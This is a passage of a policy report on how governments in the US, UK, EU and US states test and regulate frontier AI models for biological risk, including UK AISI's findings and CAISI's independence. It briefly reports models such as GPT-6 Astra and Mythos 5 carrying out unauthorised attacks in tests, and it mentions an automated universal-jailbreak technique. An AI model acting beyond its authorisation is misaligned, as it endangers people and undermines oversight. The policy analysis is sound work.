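Most of these measures are meant to prevent deliberate harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that governments should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have long happened in both legitimate research and weapons programmes. If AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, the number of accidents could rise even if no individual experiment becomes riskier.

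GovAI is especially concerned about hobbyists, new companies and poorly resourced laboratories that handle dangerous materials with little safety support. A filter that looks for malicious intent might miss them because they mean no harm. The federal research policy may also not cover them if they have no government funding.

Accidents are more frequent than attacks but usually do less damage, which is a reason not to shift too much effort away from preventing misuse. GovAI accepts this and describes biosafety as a foundation for other defences. Measures against accidents and misuse also overlap, because a laboratory that tracks its samples and trains its staff is less likely to have an accident and more likely to notice a theft.

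GovAI prioritizes four measures. The first would require evidence of good biosafety before a developer grants access to a high-risk model, which OpenAI already considers when it vets institutions. The second would create a central register of AI-related biological accidents and near misses. The third would have insurers, investors and grant-makers take safety standards into account. The fourth would set containment standards for self-driving laboratories, in which AI and robots run experiments, including conditions under which work must stop for review. The July policy relies on a researcher to notice when an experiment turns dangerous, but a self-driving laboratory may not have a researcher watching.

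## The United Kingdom, the European Union and US states

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also sell their models outside the United States, so federal policy is only one set of rules they work under. The British government tests models by agreement with developers, much as CAISI does, but has published more about the models' biological abilities. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess biological risk and can fine those that don't. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

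### How UK AISI tests biology

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Since then, companies have voluntarily let the institute test their models, but it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release.

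The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public account of the institute's biology work. The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then. One of its tests is a private set of more than 280 biology questions that require a written answer rather than a choice from a list. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models were scoring about 60% higher than the experts, which works out to a score of roughly 61%. Models also did up to 90% better than experts at advising on failed experiments.

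The models were less reliable at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases without being told which ones to look for, but they struggled to complete a design, making errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order. The report covers only models released by October 2025, so newer ones may not have this problem.

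UK AISI has also measured uplift directly. It asked people without expertise to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with AI would be about 54%.

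This is a large effect, but on writing instructions rather than following them. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI had no such clear advantage. UK AISI had some protocols tested in a real laboratory to check that its scoring system identified workable ones, which makes its result more convincing than that of a purely written exercise.

The AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but it also found that the strongest safeguards were improving. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. That improvement may not last if the experts' work can be automated. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

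UK AISI deliberately left comparisons between developers out of its trends report, so readers can't tell whose safeguards were weakest or which model gave novices the most help. It does name models in its published work on hacking. It may have good reasons to be more careful about biology, but as a result its most useful biological findings put no public pressure on any particular company.

The institute now also studies biological design tools, and on 26 October 2026 it published two studies of them. One examined open-weight protein models whose developers had left certain data out of the training. The institute found that leaving out the data worked as a safeguard and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but that further training might undo the safeguard. These findings support the case for restricting new pathogen data. The other study tested whether coding agents can rebuild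 a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool achieves less.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a 2026 job notice, describes a team of virologists, bacteriologists, engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists that plans to "hugely scale" its evaluations over the next year. Staff get access to several frontier models before release. They also need high-level security clearance, which should help the institute work with the intelligence services on tests it can't publish.

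Britain may eventually add legal duties. In July 2026 Keir Starmer's government promised in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) to examine options for legislation, including on dual-use risks from AI in biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". It also planned to decide within a year whether its guidance on screening DNA orders should become law. But that government has since left office, and its successor has so far emphasised a new laboratory.

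### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The new government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in late October 2026 as part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The initiative includes £100 million for the lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and vaccines against priority pathogens (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

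The lab's first job is to use AI models, although its name suggests another body that tests them. The government's description, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, gives the lab two initial tasks: detecting new biological threats earlier, and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Hindustan Times reported that the lab would also ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which goes further than the government did. The lab's mission includes preventing biological threats, but the announcement doesn't give the lab the job of testing commercial models or their safeguards, which remains with UK AISI.

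OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, mostly in credits for using their own products:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models for vetted users, and technical support.
- Google DeepMind has not announced a sum. Its scientists will work with the lab on research, and it "will look to" provide access to Gemini and its specialised science models, which is weaker than a promise.

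Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute its models and expertise. The lab can't spend OpenAI's or Anthropic's credits on salaries, freezers or a competitor's model, so the £200 million is worth less to it than £200 million in cash. The credits also probably cost the companies less to supply than their face value. The access may be more valuable than the credits, because without it a public laboratory developing vaccines would face the same biology filters as everyone else.

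The lab will be an independent non-profit, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It will also help Britain's medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for medicines designed by AI. The government hopes to attract philanthropic money as well, which would make the lab less dependent on the AI companies.

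### Can the government test its own donors?

The companies are giving their credits to the lab, not to UK AISI, which tests their models, so UK AISI wouldn't automatically lose anything if it reported a bad result. But both bodies belong to the same national effort, and ministers have presented the companies' support as a vote of confidence in Britain. A minister might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about a company whose models the lab uses every day, even if the company made no threat.

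The ties also predate the lab. In February 2025, the UK government gave the institute its present name and a stronger focus on security. The press release for that change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business support the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

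People also move between the UK government and AI developers. Matt Clifford, who praised the new lab in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. He knows both institutions well and has an interest in their cooperation.

UK AISI still seems to publish findings that companies would prefer it didn't. On 28 September 2026, less than a month before the lab's announcement, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack during one of the institute's own tests, an incident that embarrassed the institute too. Both reports concerned hacking, though. The institute doesn't name models when it reports on biology, so outsiders have no comparable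 way to check whether it is tough enough there.

Reid reported that the same package included another £120 million for UK AISI. Public money on that scale protects the institute's independence better than any promise from the companies could. The government could protect it further by publishing the terms of the credits, especially whether a company can withdraw them after an unfavourable test.

### What EU law requires

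The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft.

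The details of how to test for biological risk are in the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, rather than in the Act itself. A developer can follow the code or show that it complies with the Act some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code that year. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

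Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The code covers models that make CBRN weapons easier to obtain and models that make them more destructive, which roughly matches Anthropic's separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. It also covers accidents, which are part of the problem that GovAI thinks governments neglect.

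Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at virology. Under the code, it would go through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which ones it would accept.
2. It tests the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators.
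3. It decides whether its safeguards make the risk acceptable. If they don't, it must not release the model.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.
5. It keeps monitoring the model after release and updates the report if something seriously undermines those reasons.

The company still sets its own thresholds and decides whether to release the model, but unlike in the American system, it has to justify both to a regulator. The fifth step could also matter when a company loosens a filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in August 2026. If the change weakened the original justification for releasing the model, the company would have to send the AI Office an updated report. No public American rule appears to require one.

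Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

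These formal powers are strong, but using them in biology would take specialist knowledge. To order a model's withdrawal, an official must be able to show that its answers are dangerous. National governments hold most intelligence about weapons programmes, so the AI Office is less well placed than CAISI or UK AISI to build tests based on it.

Most biological design tools probably fall outside these rules. A model that only predicts protein structures is too narrow to count as "general-purpose" under the Act, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

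### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon.

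The definition excludes information that anyone could find in "substantially similar form" without an AI model. This makes a version of uplift part of the law, so the dispute over whether chatbots only repeat public information could end up in court. A judge might have to decide whether facts scattered over 20 papers are in "substantially similar form" to a chatbot's single, well-ordered answer.

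A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and protecting against them. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for any company with the heaviest duties.

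California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines such incidents narrowly. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus probably wouldn't count unless somebody was hurt. Based on Anthropic's public account, the five suspected cases of weapons-related work it disclosed in September probably wouldn't count either. The state would therefore learn about an attack more reliably than about the warning signs before it. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and they may be the state's best source of early warnings.

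New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and similar duties to publish a framework. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

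Illinois has its own measure on catastrophic AI risk, SB 315. Its thresholds, dates and duties may differ from those of the other two states.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

### How the approaches compare

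The table leaves out Illinois and covers only rules on AI models, not DNA orders or laboratory research.

| | US federal government | United Kingdom | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to test** | None; companies agree to testing | None; companies agree to testing | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk by their own published methods |
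| **Access to the model** | By agreement, often with reduced safeguards | By agreement, often before release | The Commission can require it | No general right of access for the state |
| **Power to block** | No approval power, but export controls forced Fable 5 offline | None specific to AI models | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No approval power; financial penalties |
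| **Publication** | No duty; CAISI shares results with companies confidentially | No duty; UK AISI publishes trends and some named tests | Full reports go to the AI Office; code signatories publish summaries where needed | Developers must publish frameworks and summaries of risk assessments |
| **Who may use it** | Companies decide, though officials approved some customers in 2026 | Companies decide | Companies decide; the code suggests limiting access to vetted users as one safeguard | Companies decide |

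The two columns on the left look similar because Britain and the United States built their institutes together and have tested the same companies' classifiers by attacking them. The main difference is what the authorities can do when they fail to persuade a company. The British government would have to find a general power that applied, while the American government had one in export controls, which it used against Fable 5. The EU can withdraw a model through a legal procedure, which gives the company more protection but would probably slow the EU's response in an emergency.

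The state laws add most by requiring companies to publish information. Federal testing and reviews are largely confidential, but California requires a large company to publish a summary of its own biological risk assessment when it releases a model. Because the company writes the summary, it is no substitute for an independent assessment, but the law prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

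No government in the table has written public rules on which scientists may use a model with fewer biology restrictions. The United States has come closest, by approving customers in private. None of these arrangements gives a vaccine researcher the right to know why a company rejected her application or to appeal the decision.

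## Authority, money and independence of the federal testers

Most of the federal testing described so far depends on CAISI, which a few officials could close or give a different job because Congress has never passed a law creating it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, announced plans to turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and make it industry's primary point of contact (NIST, 2025). The centre presumably works under NIST's general powers to do research and develop voluntary standards, so it can test a model that a company hands over but can't require the company to provide one.

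This weak legal footing may have helped the institute survive in 2025, because the new administration distrusted it but could reshape it without getting a bill through Congress. The next commerce secretary could do the same, or shut it down.

### What $10 million buys

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). UK AISI's budget is therefore roughly $80 million, not counting the £120 million in new funding reported in October.

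Biology is only one of CAISI's subjects, and good evidence about it is expensive. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 participants with 39 four-hour sessions each, or up to 23,868 hours. If CAISI repeated it with current models and paid participants a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay alone would come to up to about $480,000, nearly 5% of CAISI's annual budget. The laboratory, materials and supervisors would cost extra. CAISI can afford to run sets of questions on each new model, but it would struggle to check regularly how the scores relate to what people can do in a laboratory.

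CAISI has more resources than the $10 million. Developers supply models, other agencies lend specialists, and SecureBio, RAND and Scale AI collaborate on research, but any of these organizations could stop helping.

Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. A tester who checks only the final result can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. For example, an agent might produce a correct DNA design after ignoring an instruction to avoid a dangerous sequence. Someone has to read the whole record of what the agent did, and CAISI has little money to pay people to do this.

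OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may believe that better federal testing would make everyone safer, and it may also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

### Three heads in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot in *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. In a milder account that sources gave to Mitchell (2026) for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Commerce had picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding.

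Burns would have had to oversee tests of Anthropic, his old employer, and its competitors, which is a conflict of interest, though he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. If the Post's sources were right, the dispute with Anthropic probably mattered more than any general rule about conflicts. Such a rule would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have worked for the companies that make them.

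His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The Commerce Department told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director, but did not explain why Fall was leaving. Raman still held both jobs in November. He also has to run the rest of NIST, and an acting director cannot easily refuse a request from the White House.

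### The halt in public reports

It is unclear who told CAISI to stop publishing, or exactly when. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry on an anonymous tracker, attributes the decision to administration officials including Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. It describes the halt as lasting until agencies had implemented the June order on AI security. The entry is a weak source because it credits CAISI with publishing more than 40 evaluations, when NIST had reported only that the centre had completed that many.

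The evidence that the reports worried Congress is stronger. Senator Budd's office (2026) published his 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science director about reports of an order to stop. The Associated Press reported that Congress was asking about the missing reports in August.

But CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Either the halt came later than the tracker suggests, or officials made an exception for foreign competitors. If they made an exception, Americans could read about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not of the models most of them use.

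The halt changed less for biology than it seems to, because the government's last public findings about an American model's biological abilities were already 18 months old in June.

### How the Super Intelligence Force fits in

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days began on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

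*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the force's leaders divided the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and, with the national cyber director, runs a group on the September accord. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But according to the White House's account of the first meeting, as reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, members discussed no new laws or rules, so companies have to guess how much delay the government will accept.

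These plans don't explain what CAISI is supposed to do, and none of the force's four leaders works for the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* lists six offices that Clayton has worked closely with as chair, including the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Pentagon's research office, but Commerce and CAISI are not among them. The list came from one White House official talking mostly about cybersecurity, so it doesn't prove that the force has ignored CAISI.

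Their work does overlap. Hindustan Times reported that the force's findings will cover standards for advanced models, which NIST usually handles. Michael's warning system will need people who can tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, and CAISI's staff did this kind of work when they tested Fable 5's safeguards.

MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes a statement from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcoming Clayton's appointment. But Warner said nobody yet knew what authority the role would have, or whether it would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. The White House's account of the first meeting did not answer these questions.

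The Justice Department has a clearer connection to Clayton's group. Its own task force, which includes the FBI, is the department's main contact with the group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order to the FBI, the case has an obvious route to prosecutors. But the public has no way to know who is told, or what they have to do, when CAISI finds that an unreleased model is dangerously good at virology.

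### Closeness to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The article does not name the office, which may or may not be part of the force. Their account fits news from October of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions on subjects including bioweapons, and that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, said the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

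Influence could also work against a company. The administration had penalised Anthropic in one dispute and reportedly removed Burns because of his time there. If CAISI found that Anthropic's biology filter was weak, the finding might look like retaliation even if it was correct. People might also see a clean result for a friendly company as a favour. CAISI can answer either suspicion only if outsiders can see how it reached its results.

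Supporters of the new arrangement reply that a small centre inside a standards agency is easy to ignore. They argue that if its staff work with people who see the president, a warning about a model might reach someone who can act on it, and the centre might get more money. They have a point about attention, since the June order did not mention CAISI. As of November there was little sign of extra money, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

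The White House has also been an unstable backer of the testers. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a rivalry in which Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved in AI policy, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. By late November, Cairncross himself had been removed. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job (*White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, carried by Hindustan Times). Clayton is now acting national cyber director as well as intelligence director and chair of the force.

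CAISI has always been exposed to politics, because it answers to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. The informality of the new arrangement is the bigger problem, because an informal request to withhold a report may leave no record, and staff may not know whether they can refuse it. An order from the secretary would probably leave a memo that an inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for.

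### What secrecy protects

Keeping test results secret stops attackers from learning about jailbreaks and protects companies' prototypes. It also encourages companies to be candid with testers, who can then get flaws fixed that they might never hear about if they insisted on publishing.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, sent the White House a letter urging it to release the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models, CBS News reported. Tim Harper of the center said the public "has a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is".

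The arguments for hiding test results mostly don't apply to the framework. Publishing a definition of "national security risk" or a deadline for a review wouldn't help anyone grow a virus. The largest developers met officials to discuss the framework in August, so they already know more about it than the public does. That weakens an argument officials could make for secrecy, that a company that knew the threshold would train its model to score just below it. Smaller developers and most biosecurity researchers have to rely on press reports.

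For test results, the Associated Press compares AI with cars. Government researchers crash cars into walls, share the results with the public and set national standards. The comparison is imperfect, because a published crash test doesn't make a car more dangerous, while a published jailbreak may make a model more dangerous. But a buyer can learn how a car performed without the engineering data, and CAISI could separate its findings from its methods in a similar way:

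| | What CAISI could publish | What it should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Name, version, dates of access, and which safeguards were on | Trade secrets about its design |
| **The test** | Subjects covered, number of questions, and who the human experts were | The questions, and anything based on intelligence |
| **The result** | Whether the model did worse than, as well as or better than the experts, with a margin of error | Answers and transcripts |
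| **The safeguards** | How many serious weaknesses testers found, and how many the developer fixed | How to exploit them |
| **The outcome** | What the developer changed, and whether it waited for the results before releasing the model | Advice that would reveal an unfixed weakness |

CAISI could publish its test report a few weeks after a model's release, as its predecessor did in 2024. If a serious weakness was still unfixed, it could hold back part of the report for longer and say only that it was doing so. It could at least confirm that classified tests took place.

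Even a short summary could tell an attacker which model is best at virology, which may be why UK AISI left comparisons between companies out of its trends report. But developers already advertise their models' biology skills in launch posts, so a federal summary would tell an attacker little more. Everyone else would learn more from it, because they now have only the companies' own claims that the safeguards work.

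Publication would also help answer Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, who asked what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. A company can limit outside evaluators' access or stop hiring them. CAISI also depends on a company's consent, but it can draw on classified knowledge of weapons programmes and doesn't need the company's business. The public benefits much less from those advantages if it never sees CAISI's conclusions.

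### A law for CAISI

A House Science Committee bill would write the centre into law. The committee was already working on broader AI legislation and held a hearing in January to inform its work on reauthorising the National AI Initiative Act, a 2020 law on federal AI research, according to the committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

A law would mainly make the centre more stable. A secretary couldn't abolish CAISI if Congress had created it, and officials couldn't quietly drop biology if the law listed it among the centre's duties. Representative Lori Trahan similarly complained to CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation.

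A law that only named CAISI would leave its budget and acting director unchanged, and wouldn't require it to publish anything about its tests. To deal with the failures of 2026, Congress would need to give the director a fixed term, require a public summary of each test and name the official to whom the centre reports. A fixed term might not protect a director for long, because presidents have disputed limits on their power to remove officials. Congress would also have to provide the money separately, because authorising an agency doesn't fund it. Even then, developers could still refuse CAISI access to their models unless Congress made testing compulsory, which the administration opposes.

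Trahan's FRONTIER Act deals with incident reports, and the two bills that NTI supports deal with DNA orders, so none of them would make CAISI more independent. The new Democratic majorities improve the chances of a vote in 2027, but Trump could veto any bill that passes.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) place model testing in a much larger programme in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. They give 15 pages to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI, and discuss liability and the Defense Production Act separately. Risks from general-purpose models are one topic in their chapter on prevention. The next four chapters cover detecting an outbreak, working out who caused it, responding, and keeping the country running. They argue that abilities once limited to state programmes are spreading to new actors. If so, some attackers will use models that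 CAISI has not tested, and a law about CAISI would not help hospitals treat the victims.

### Triggers agreed in advance

In 2023 a father and daughter in a remote Cambodian village caught H5N1 influenza, and the daughter died. Raj Panjabi, then the White House's top biosecurity official, had to decide whether to alert President Biden. He and his colleagues had already agreed that they would treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and decided that the president didn't need to know yet.

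Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, wants the same discipline for AI. He is watching for three signs, and pairs each with an action:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. The action is to have independent evaluators red-team models before deployment.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. The action is to build watermarking and tracing into biological design tools.
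- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The action is to expand screening at DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers.

This proposal aims to fix the failure to decide what should happen after a finding. Anthropic disclosed five suspected misuse cases and closed the accounts, but no public rule specified what the government should do next. Written triggers would also make it harder for a company to redefine a threshold as a model approached it, which is one possible reading of Anthropic's new wording for CB-2.

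But the actions Panjabi lists are mostly ways to notice or block the danger, and several have to be in place before the sign can appear. In Cambodia, the trigger would have led to a briefing for the president and a decision on whether to spend billions on vaccines. An equivalent for AI would specify, for example, that the developer must tighten its filter within a week or that vetted users temporarily lose access to certain answers.

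The signs also need numerical thresholds. Without them, an agency that wanted to raise the alarm could cite UK AISI's study of novices writing protocols as evidence that the first sign has already appeared, and one that wanted to wait could cite Active Site's laboratory trial.

Suppose officials agreed to set the threshold for concern at a doubling of novices' odds of success in a laboratory trial. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss a doubling even if it were real. A larger trial would be more likely to detect it, but CAISI would have to find the money to run one.

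### Assurance before a "Bio Mythos"

The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* treats the episode as a warning, because officials improvised even though cybersecurity experts had predicted for years that models would learn to hack. SecureBio expects models' abilities in biology to grow gradually rather than cross one clear line, so officials could find it even harder to know when to act. RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which suggests there is still some time to prepare.

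SecureBio proposes that the government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models for testing and fixed the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. Evaluators would use standard tests so that scores could be compared across models. A national standard would also replace the rules that each company now writes for itself, and would keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default.

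These measures would mainly fix the shortage of comparable, independent evidence. A purchasing rule is realistic because the government can set conditions for its own suppliers without regulating everyone else. But it wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government, and the access standard couldn't control models people had already downloaded. Protection from lawsuits could backfire if an easy test were enough to earn it. Virginia is studying a voluntary version, in which expert bodies would check systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that passed.

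SecureBio builds and licenses biological evaluations, so it would gain from this plan. That is a reason for CAISI, or another body that doesn't sell to AI developers, to set the standard, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

SecureBio combines several benchmarks into a Bio Capabilities Index, and frontier models' scores have clearly risen over time. But some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. A government that used these scores as an early warning could mistake a model that refuses more for a less capable one, so it would need to test versions with reduced safeguards.

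SecureBio acknowledges that its plan does not settle who could declare that a model had crossed a threshold, or what should happen next. Triggers like Panjabi's could set the response in advance. Deciding who has the power to make that declaration would require a law or a presidential order, as it did for hacking in June.
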